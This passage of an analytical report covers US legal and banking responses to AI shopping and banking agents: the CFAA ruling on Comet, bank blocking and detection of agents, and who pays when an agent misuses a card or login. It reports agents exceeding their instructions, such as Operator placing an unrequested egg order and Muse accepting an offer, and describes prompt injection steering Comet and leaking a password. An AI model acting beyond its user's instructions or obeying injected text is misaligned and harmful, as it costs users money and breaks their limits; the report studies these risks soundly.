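The California law defines access more broadly and covers causing input to a computer. Smith reached the same result because liability under that law also depends on which person caused the access. This reasoning is less convincing, since a company whose servers choose the clicks arguably causes the input.

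### Amazon's reply and the Facebook precedent

Amazon argued that the agent's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct them. The customer names a product, and the software works out how to get it. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had described the agent as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout.

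Fowler asked Operator to search for eggs, but it chose a shop and placed an order. Autofill doesn't do that, so the Safari comparison is strained. The court's reasoning applies better to an agent that does what its user asked than to one that makes an unrequested purchase, though the appeal did not involve such a purchase.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power ran a website that showed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. One of its promotions caused messages to go to users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on and got around Facebook's blocks on Power's IP addresses, according to PYMNTS. The court held Power liable under the CFAA because the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its permission.

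Power's case closely resembles Comet's, because in both users agreed, the platform objected, and the company continued. Chesney relied on the precedent when she granted the injunction. Smith distinguished it because the 2016 court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had then considered only whether Power had permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused the messages without first going through a user's machine.

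The case Perplexity relied on most was not a perfect match either. In 2022 a district court had refused to hold the company BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users. Smith noted that Comet's agent appears to do more than collect data passively. He did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so a company that does enter a platform's computers still needs the platform's permission.

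### Agents that run in the developer's cloud

The ruling gives Muse much less protection. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact the shop directly. A court could find that Meta enters the shop's computers and apply *Power Ventures*, under which the customer's consent would not be enough once the shop had objected. Operator and ChatGPT agent also worked from the developer's machines. No court has applied the August decision to this design, but Cooley expects agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay to face greater legal risk.

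The lawyer Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, considers the location of the software a poor test, partly because agents are moving to their developers' servers. He argues that if an agent is acting for the customer, its developer should share the customer's permission to use the site, and lose it only when the developer uses the session for its own purposes. This would treat Comet and Muse alike, which seems sensible, since a customer buying groceries may not know or care where the browser runs. But a shop never sees what the customer asked the agent to do. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest during a lawsuit.

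The facts about Comet may also change. In September Amazon filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Perhaps this is because the agent communicates differently on those devices, but that is a guess. The August ruling assessed Amazon's chances on an early record, and Amazon may still win on a different one.

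### What else a shop can try

Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). They would therefore prohibit an agent from signing in and placing orders, even if it identifies itself.

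A company that loses under hacking law may still win under contract law. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from its public pages. LinkedIn lost an appeal on its CFAA argument but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon would have more difficulty, because hiQ had broken an agreement it had itself accepted, whereas the footnote refers to terms for Amazon's users. Amazon's simplest contractual remedy would be to close the accounts of customers who use Comet. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had done so, presumably because these customers want to buy things from it.

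Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the customers' position in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the customer is the one accessing the site, Amazon might sue the customer instead of Perplexity. Smith's concern about criminal liability makes a CFAA claim against an ordinary shopper look weak, but a breach of Amazon's terms is easier to show.

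Amazon may have other claims against Perplexity. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here the servers), tortious interference, and federal rules against circumventing technical protections. The panel did not decide any of these.

The ruling also does not stop a shop from blocking agents with software. Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic and browser data to build a "fingerprint" of Comet's agent, according to a court brief that Wu quotes. Blocking agents this way takes continuing work, because a new version of the browser may have a different fingerprint. A shop that blocks too broadly will also turn away human customers.

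### The effect on payments

The August ruling makes hacking law an unreliable way for shops to exclude agents like Comet. A shop that objects to them has to detect and block them, or give them an approved way to buy. The ruling also affects how developers build agents. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents use. This is reasonable legal advice, but it favours the design in which an agent is most likely to find stored cards and open sessions.

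| | Agent in the customer's browser, such as Comet | Agent in the developer's cloud, such as Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the shop | The customer's | The developer's |
| Position under the CFAA | Customer enters, on the facts of the August ruling | Undecided, with more risk for the developer |
| Blocking by the shop | Harder, because requests come from the customer's connection | Easier, because requests come from the developer's machines |
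| Saved cards and open sessions at the start | Often already in the browser | None until the user connects accounts |

If a shop succeeds in blocking agents, it closes off a way for them to spend without a cap. But blocking also gives developers a reason to hide their agents, since those that identify themselves are the first to be shut out, and a shop can't ask a hidden agent for a mandate.

An agent that uses an approved route no longer has that reason to hide. Wu describes several such routes. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has opened its checkout to agents through Agentic Storefronts. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets a merchant sell through an agent while remaining the seller. Google's AP2 adds the signed mandates. The shop then knows that an agent is ordering, and the payment system can check the order against the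 customer's limits.

An agent can still buy through the customer's own login even when there is an approved route. A spending cap would cover all of the agent's purchases at that shop only if the shop accepted agents through the capped channel and kept them out of ordinary customer accounts.

### Choice and competition against security and mistaken orders

One argument for letting customers bring their own agents is competition. Amazon sells agentic products too, and its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites. If a shop could ban rival agents just by objecting to them, it could steer customers towards its own. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". A ban could also affect people who aren't shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, points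 out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts.

Amazon's security argument did poorly in court. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks that other researchers had reported, and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the examples in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon's worry is still reasonable. Zenity showed that a stranger could use a calendar invitation to steer Comet inside a signed-in browser, and an Amazon account is an obvious target for the same method. The customer stands to lose the most from such an attack, but the shop would have to deal with the fraudulent orders.

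Amazon also argued that it would lose goodwill because the agent might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. Smith found this too abstract, and thought it just as unclear how far customers would hold the agent responsible, since they had chosen to use it. He may be right about goodwill, but a shop still has to ship and take back a wrong order, whoever the customer blames. Amazon would have had a stronger case with figures for returns and complaints on Comet's orders. It may have been unable to produce them, because it cannot count orders from an agent it doesn't recognise.

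Walmart plans instead to let customers authorise agents and to mark the orders those agents place. Walmart could then compare agents' returns, complaints and fraud with those of human shoppers. The marks would also help Walmart and a customer agree on whether an agent had placed an order, although who pays for a mistaken order is a separate legal question.

A mark that identifies an agent doesn't limit what it can spend. If the customer with the $50 wallet authorised an agent at Walmart without setting an amount there, the agent could still put $83 of groceries on the saved card. Walmart would know an agent had placed the order, but not that it had exceeded a limit, unless the authorisation included the limit and Walmart's software enforced it. An agent that used the customer's ordinary login without registering might leave no mark.

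## What US banks saw and blocked in October and November 2026

Banks find agents as hard to recognise as shops do, and an agent inside a bank account may be able to move money without buying anything. In September 2026 NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders called for stronger safeguards on shopping by agents. According to ConsumerAffairs, which drew on Reuters, they worried that agents would type card details straight into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also wanted sellers and developers to disclose when AI takes part in a transaction. Reports of what banks had actually found came a month later.

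### The Axios report of 22 October

On 22 October, Axios reported that large US banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of the agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. Its sources were mostly unnamed bank executives and other people familiar with the matter.

The agents' presence is plausible because in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Reuters separately confirmed, from two people familiar with the situation, that banks were blocking agents from customer accounts.

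The evidence that agents acted on their own is weaker. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS News that the reporting had found evidence that "appeared to look like" agents taking actions nobody had authorised. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives one example, an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Mills also said the agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. *Водещи банки в САЩ засичат AI агенти*, a detailed Bulgarian retelling of the Axios report, also mentions calls to call centres but describes no specific transfer or purchase.

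A bank can easily misjudge such a case because it doesn't see the conversation between the customer and the agent. If a customer tells an agent to "sort out" a duplicate fee, the agent may reasonably phone the bank, and the customer may still be surprised. To show that the agent exceeded its instructions, the bank would need the instructions or at least a complaint from the customer. The published accounts of the Axios report mention neither.

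Axios did not say how many accounts were affected and identified no confirmed losses. Gulf News, which drew on Axios and Reuters, also found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. But some losses could have gone unnoticed, because a bank that mistakes an agent for its customer will also record the agent's bad transfer as the customer's own.

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", though it had begun blocking outside agents. CBS News reported a broader denial, covering any unauthorised agent activity. That would include an agent that does exactly what the customer wants but uses a shared password, because the bank considers such an agent unauthorised.

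David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, objected to the Axios report on similar grounds. He wrote on X that most of the activity it described appeared to come from customers sharing their logins with agents such as Muse and Instinct. He argued that this might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. Sacks cited no data, but his interpretation matches what Mills said. A banking industry source similarly warned Reuters that banks can't automatically call such activity unauthorised.

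Still, a customer who lets an agent log in has not necessarily agreed to everything it does there. Matt Robb gave Muse permission to message buyers but did not expect it to accept an offer for his keyboard. Someone who shares a bank login so an agent can review their spending may be just as surprised if it transfers money.

### How many agents Schwab blocks

The only public counts of blocked agents come from Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, described the number in three ways within about two weeks.

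On an earnings call in mid-October, Schwab's CEO said he received a daily report on blocked agents and that "it's not many". He then told Bloomberg that Schwab was blocking major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* gives this as ten to twenty times. On 28 October, he told financial advisers at a conference in Boston that Schwab might see "a particular AI agent" try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* puts the figure for Muse alone at dozens a week.

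All of these could be accurate. Wurster was speaking loosely, and on 28 October he may have been thinking of the busiest agent. Attempts may also have increased, since Muse was only a few weeks old. The figures may also count different things. National Law Review (2026) describes the Bloomberg figure as attempts to move client money, whereas the conference figure covers attempts to log in. But an agent that Schwab stops at login never reaches a transfer, so the difference may be only in wording.

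A cautious reading is that by late October Schwab was blocking tens of login attempts a week from at least one major agent. Nobody has published the total for all agents. If five agents each made 50 attempts a week, the total would be 250, which is very few for a firm of Schwab's size. The number of customers could be even lower, because an agent that fails to log in may try again.

Wurster concluded that few clients want to give agents their credentials. He may be right, but the count covers only the agents that Schwab recognised. He also had investors to reassure, because fear of Muse had pushed shares in Schwab and its competitor LPL Financial down more than 6% in a single session. PYMNTS reports from its own research that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking. But these users are unusually keen, and people can get financial advice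 from an AI system without giving it a password.

### Telling an agent from its customer

National Law Review points out that an agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. A second-factor code doesn't help if the customer gives it to the agent. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that speakers at a conference in June blamed defences designed for human users. Those defences are mainly meant to catch thieves, but here the customer has given the agent access.

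A bank still has some signals to work with:

- **Network address.** Muse's connections from Meta's cloud stand out, unlike those of an agent in the customer's own browser.
- **Device and browser.** A cloud agent may appear as a device the bank hasn't seen before. Technical details of the browser can also give an agent away, as Amazon found with Comet.
- **Behaviour.** Software may fill in a form faster than a person could, or move through pages in an unusually regular pattern.
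- **Self-identification.** Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, with which a personal agent could signal to a company that it is acting for a customer.

Poppy would help only with agents that use it, and blocking agents discourages its use. A bank can use the other signals to estimate the probability that it is dealing with an agent, but even a good test produces many false alarms when agents are rare.

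Suppose a bank handles a million logins a week, 100 of them from agents. Its test for agents catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the human customers. It will then flag 95 agents and about 1,000 people, so fewer than one in ten flagged logins will come from an agent. Blocking every flagged login would lock those people out too. The bank could ask for an extra code instead, which inconveniences people less but stops an agent only if the agent cannot get the code.

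Recognising that a login comes from software also solves only part of the problem. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to know whether the customer authorised the agent or it was acting on its own, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Network addresses and typing patterns can't show what the customer asked for, so a bank needs a record of the request, such as an AP2 mandate.

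The Reuters source was more confident, and said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. The two accounts may describe different agents, some easier to spot than others. To measure its success rate, a bank would have to run known agents on test accounts and count how many got through, because it can't tell from the agents it has caught how many it missed. No bank has published such a test.

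### Access rules at JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab

All four firms restrict agents that act in accounts with a customer's login, and all four let approved tools read some account data.

| Firm | Agent using the customer's login | What approved tools may do | Moving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Read data such as balances through providers such as Plaid | No transfers or bill payments |
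| Citigroup | Not permitted | Limited reading through certain providers | No direct transactions |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Read balances | A human should authorise money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Read balances and research; some clients also trade | Not permitted |

A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank has not announced a date for giving agents direct access.

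Bank of America seems more open to a compromise. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. This could work like ChatGPT Wallet, in which the agent prepares the payment and a person approves it. It would protect customers best if the bank itself showed the amount and the recipient, because agents have given users wrong totals before.

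Schwab's ban on moving money means an agent can't send a client's savings to a stranger. An agent that can trade can still lose those savings by buying the wrong shares. Wurster said that some clients already trade through language models and APIs, and that this use is growing. He did not say whether the client has to approve each trade.

Other firms give agents more freedom. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* lists Wells Fargo among the banks stepping up restrictions, but the bank's online terms that took effect on 24 November permit agents at the customer's own risk and let the bank limit or end an agent's access. Since May, the brokerage Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval for each one.

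Since mid-November, other banks have mostly changed their rules on who is responsible for losses. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup, PNC and Citizens revised their terms to hold customers responsible for their agents' actions. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (1 December 2026) describes the new terms but names no bank customer who has lost money through an agent.

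### What read-only access allows

Read-only access lets an agent see account information but not change it. In the usual arrangement, the customer chooses their bank in an app, then signs in on the bank's own page and selects the accounts to share. The bank issues a digital key to the app or to a data company such as Plaid. The key can only read the selected data, and the bank refuses any request to send money with it. The agent never receives the customer's password, and the customer can cancel the key without changing the password.

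This effectively caps the agent's spending at zero, because the bank's software enforces the limit whatever the agent tries. The cap applies only to that connection, so an agent that also has the customer's password can still try to log in the ordinary way.

Not all connections "through Plaid" offer this protection. Mother Jones notes that users may go through their bank's portal or give Plaid their bank login. If they give Plaid the login, it holds a password that permits more than reading, and the restriction depends on how Plaid behaves. Schwab is building its connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK points out that MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself, so Schwab has to restrict what each connection can do.

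Read-only access to a bank account can also be risky. Balances and past payments reveal a lot about a person, and an agent that follows a prompt injection could leak them. In the United States, an account number and the bank's routing number can be enough to set up a direct debit, so a read-only connection is safer if it hides part of the account number.

Limiting an agent to read-only access to a bank account does little to stop it from shopping. The grocery customer's agent could still charge $83 of groceries to the card saved at the shop, even if it couldn't move money out of the bank. Read-only access could also help someone notice the purchase. A separate program that could read both the card account and the wallet's log would show that the shop had charged $83 a minute after the wallet refused that amount.

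AI companies have begun to offer tools of this kind. TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini gained a read-only feature for analysing spending through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November. Sacks called read-only permission "a sensible interim step" and wanted banks to support customer-directed agents next. He cited American Express, an authorised connection in Muse, which he said makes it easy for users to grant, limit and revoke access.

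US law is unsettled on whether banks must provide such access and whether they may charge for it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. A court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the largest banks' deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. In August the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could determine whether an AI agent qualifies.

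### JPMorgan's block on card numbers

Banks have less control over a shop's checkout than over their own login pages. On 13 November the Wall Street Journal reported, in the article that Mint republished, that JPMorgan, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, had been blocking agents when customers gave them their card details. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission, so a bank that keeps agents out of deposit accounts may still accept their card purchases.

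The Journal attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter and did not explain how JPMorgan recognises an agent. The payment request does not show whether a person or an agent filled in the form. JPMorgan might recognise payments that pass through a known agent company, or notice when such a company checks a newly saved card. Neither method would catch an agent that enters the card details through the customer's own browser.

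Executives at other large banks told the Journal that agents were difficult or impossible to spot. Their view is plausible because a card payment carries limited data, and JPMorgan has not published how many agents it stops. But the executives also have an interest in saying so, since it excuses their decision not to try.

JPMorgan has also been slow to accept the agentic tokens that Visa and Mastercard provide and that Stripe uses in Link. Unlike a bare card number, such a token shows the issuer that an agent is buying and can show whether the agent is trusted. By holding back, JPMorgan gives up information that is hard to get another way. The Journal reported that the bank was "at odds with" the technology but did not explain why. The bank could be objecting to a real weakness in the technology, its own liability or Stripe's growing role between the bank and its customers.

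As an exception to the block, Link can still use a Chase card through a single-use virtual card, and Stripe charges the customer's real card just after the purchase.

### Could blocking approved routes make agents harder to see?

Suppose the grocery customer has connected a Chase card to a wallet with a $50 cap, and JPMorgan refuses the wallet's payments. The customer could shop in person or connect another bank's card, and nobody would lose any protection. But JPMorgan's rule would increase the risk it was meant to reduce if the customer instead told the agent to use the card saved in the grocery account. That purchase would have no spending cap, and JPMorgan would see an ordinary grocery charge.

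The reports on these blocks contain no evidence that customers are doing this. In comments to the Journal, Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, predicted that banks could delay agent shopping by "a year or two" but couldn't stop people using agents to spend their own money. His company is working on such payments.

The closest thing to an example is the virtual card that Link uses for Chase cards. Spending is still capped, but the payment that reaches JPMorgan lacks the information an agentic token would carry. Even in this case, no published figures show that customers took this route because the bank had refused another.

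Stripe could help settle the question by counting the Link users who replaced a Chase card after the block began. Walmart plans to mark agents' orders, and could check whether the share paid with saved Chase cards rises relative to the share paid with cards from banks that accept agents. Schwab's weekly counts would be a poor guide, because they could fall either if clients stopped using agents or if agents became harder to detect.

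### Payment agents in the OCC's highest risk tier

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework sorts uses into four levels of risk. The highest level includes payment agents that act on their own, and the lowest includes internal tools that never handle customer data, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026).

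The OCC's framework covers the agents that banks use. It contains no rating of Muse and no instruction to block customers' agents. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new legal requirements and that its examples are illustrative. The framework shows that the OCC considers autonomous payments risky, but it adds no evidence that agents have harmed customers.

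The OCC's reasoning applies to customers' agents too. It judges risk by what a system can do and how serious a failure would be, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. It also warns that a person who merely clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. A reviewer needs enough information to judge the action and the power to stop it, and the same standard could apply to an agent's confirmation prompts.

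### The banks' interest in keeping deposits

Banks have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money, because many customers leave cash in accounts that pay almost no interest. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which agents continually move household savings to whichever account pays most. He compared the average checking account, which pays about 0.1%, with some online alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5% (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*).

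At those rates, $10,000 earns either $10 a year or $330 to $500. An agent that moved the money would earn the customer at least $320 more a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds for its loans. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly. But many don't bother, and an agent could do it for them. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash that would sweep customers' money between accounts, and Schwab is introducing an AI assistant called Charley.

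The security concerns still have some basis. The Comet demonstrations showed that an outsider could steer an agent inside a signed-in browser, and a bank transfer can be hard to recover. A ban on moving money protects customers from theft and the bank from losing deposits, so the ban alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. A bank's treatment of transfers to the customer's own account at another bank would be better evidence. These transfers carry less risk of theft than payments to strangers but reduce the bank's deposits just as much, so a bank concerned mainly with theft should allow them first, with a cap and the customer's approval.

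The deposit motive explains JPMorgan's card block less well. Issuers earn fees when customers use their cards, so refusing agents' purchases reduces the bank's income, at least in the short run. The bank more likely acted because it was worried about fraud and liability, and perhaps also because it didn't want Stripe and the agent companies to decide how customers pay.

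## Who pays when an agent misuses a card or login

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop for no more than $800, a limit that exists only in the instruction, and the agent orders one for $2,000 from a genuine shop. The shop delivers what the agent ordered and won't take it back. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid, because different laws cover credit cards, consumers' bank accounts and business transfers. Each law has its own test for whether a payment was authorised, and a payment can pass that test even if the customer never wanted to make it.

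### Paying by credit card

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which puts it into practice, limit what cardholders owe for unauthorised use of a credit card. Under the regulation's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), use is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority is what reasonably follows from it. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the user has permission. Whether any of these exists is mostly a matter of state law.

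The laptop order probably counts as authorised. According to the commentary, a cardholder who lets a family member or coworker make purchases must pay even when that person exceeds the permission given. This liability ends only when the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to an agent, the customer owes the full $2,000. A customer who keeps the laptop would also struggle to claim they didn't benefit from the purchase.

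The commentary is about people, and software is not a legal person, but that may not help the customer. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet under hacking law, then only the cardholder used the card, and the protection against unauthorised use doesn't apply.

Court decisions about human users support the same conclusion. In *Towers World Airways*, a 1991 Second Circuit case, a man with permission to charge aviation fuel for some flights also charged it for others. The cardholder had to pay because the fuel sellers couldn't have known about the restriction. A shop that receives a stored card from an agent can't see the $800 limit either. In a later case, excerpted on FindLaw, an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use her employer's American Express card. The D.C. Circuit held that the employer had given her apparent authority by paying the monthly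 statements without objection. Someone who keeps paying for an agent's unwanted purchases may likewise weaken a later claim.

If a court found the use unauthorised, the customer would owe at most $50, and probably nothing, because the commentary rules out any liability when someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card. The customer would therefore realistically owe either $2,000 for the laptop or nothing.

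Even a customer who authorised a purchase can dispute it. Regulation Z lets cardholders raise most of their claims against the shop with the card issuer, and withhold the unpaid part of the price in the meantime. A customer who has paid off $1,500 of a $2,000 purchase can therefore withhold only $500. Cardholders must first try to settle with the shop. In most cases the price must also exceed $50, and the purchase must have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place. Regulation Z has a separate procedure for billing errors, which include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed.

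Both procedures would suit an order from a fake shop that never delivers, but neither suits the laptop well, because the shop fulfilled the order it received. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm warns that customers who dislike what the agent chose have a reason to describe their complaint as a delivery problem. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, not the card issuer.

Fowler would have had a somewhat stronger claim over the eggs than our customer has over the laptop, because he never gave Operator permission to buy anything. But he had signed Operator in to an account with a saved card, which a court might treat as apparent authority, and he also received the eggs.

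### Paying by debit card or bank transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* describes the protection for credit cards as much broader.

Regulation E seems more generous to the customer in one respect, because apparent authority alone doesn't make the customer liable. Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer by someone else is unauthorised if that person had no actual authority and the customer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the "access device", until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An access device is any means of starting a transfer, such as a debit card or PIN. Wells Fargo's *Online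 Access Agreement* (2026) includes a username and password in its own definition of an access device.

CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes customers "fully liable" when someone they allowed to make transfers exceeds that permission. A user who gave the agent a debit card or bank login would therefore probably lose the whole $2,000. The law firm on Mondaq considers this largely settled, whether the helper is human or AI, but it cites no court decision about an AI agent. The official commentary's examples are again a family member and a coworker.

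The customer also has fewer remedies than with a credit card. Regulation E gives customers no right to take a complaint about the goods to the bank. The card networks' own rules often allow a dispute when a debit purchase never arrives, but a shop that delivered the right laptop would probably win.

If the customer reports a transfer as unauthorised, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. A customer whose access device is lost or stolen is liable for at most $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they report it later. A customer who does not report an unauthorised transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

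Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, recommends giving an agent a dedicated checking account with a limited balance, according to Kiplinger. If that account had held $800 and had no overdraft, the bank would have declined the laptop order. The balance would cap the agent's spending as long as the agent had no other card to use.

### Paying from a business account

A business that pays by bank transfer falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A payment order is authorised if the business permitted it or is bound by it under the law of agency. Even an unauthorised order generally binds the business if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An agent with the company's password and access to its login codes could pass such a procedure.

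The business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that whoever caused the order was not someone it had entrusted with its payments and did not gain access through a source it controlled. A company that had set up the agent to pay for supplies would find this very hard to prove, so it would probably bear the $2,000 and have to seek a refund from the seller. If the order was unauthorised and the bank had skipped the agreed procedure, the bank would owe a refund with interest, as long as the business objected within a year.

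Regulation Z's limits on liability for unauthorised credit card use protect organisations as well as consumers. But an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree different liability terms with the organisation. The right to withhold payment during a dispute with a shop covers only consumer purchases.

### When an attacker misled the agent

The rules are least clear if a prompt injection caused the agent to order the laptop. Who pays may depend largely on whether the attacker obtained a credential or only steered the agent.

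An agent might leak a bank password, as Comet did in Zenity's demonstration, and a thief might later use it from another computer. The customer gave the password to the agent, not to the thief. Under the CFPB's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who started it obtained the access device, here the password, from the consumer through fraud. This should protect the customer, although a bank might argue that the thief obtained the password from the agent's developer rather than from the customer.

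If the attacker only steers the agent, the attacker never obtains a credential, and the agent pays from the customer's own session. For credit cards, the commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which could include an attacker who caused the purchase with hidden text. The Regulation E commentary has no such phrase. A bank could argue that the customer's chosen agent started the transfer, and compare it to a scam in which victims send the money themselves, which US law generally treats as authorised. The customer could answer that the attacker started the transfer and used the agent as a tool. Both arguments are reasonable, and the law firm's article on Mondaq doesn't address this case.

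| How the agent paid | Agent ignores the $800 limit | Hidden text steers the agent | Thief uses a leaked credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Customer, unless the shop broke the agreement | Untested; the wording on fraud favours the customer | Shop or issuer |
| Consumer bank account | Customer | Untested; harder for the customer | Bank, apart from the customer's share under Regulation E |
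| Business transfer | Business | Probably the business, if the bank followed the procedure | Probably the business, if the leak came from a source it controlled |

The customer could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The law firm considers this the main unresolved question, because the payment statutes don't settle it and courts would have to apply general principles case by case. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In the firm's example, an agent books a trip that meets every condition the user gave, but with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags between flights. The user could argue that any ticket has to be usable, even if they didn't list that as a condition.

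The laptop is an easier case, because the user set a numerical limit and the agent exceeded it. Even so, the user would need the chat log, and the developer's terms might limit what it owes. According to the firm, Visa requires companies that let agents place orders to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Those records could help a customer prove what they asked for. A company that complies can still face a claim if its agent exceeds the customer's instructions.

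### What the Wells Fargo and Chase terms change

Wells Fargo updated its online terms, effective 24 November 2026. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns that the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". National Law Review describes the clause more firmly, saying that the bank deems every transaction an agent starts authorised and accepts no duty to monitor the agent. Under the May edition of the agreement, customers had already authorised all actions by their human representatives, "including those you did not want or intend", and were responsible for them unless the law prohibited this.

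Under Chase's new Digital Services Agreement, a customer who gives an agent access similarly authorises everything it does, according to National Law Review, which dates the change to 1 January 2027. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, which draws on the finance site Moneywise, gives the agreement's effective date as 27 October 2026. Perhaps the bank published the terms in October and gave existing customers until January, but that is a guess. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website already make users responsible if an agent misinterprets their instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it", as in the laptop order.

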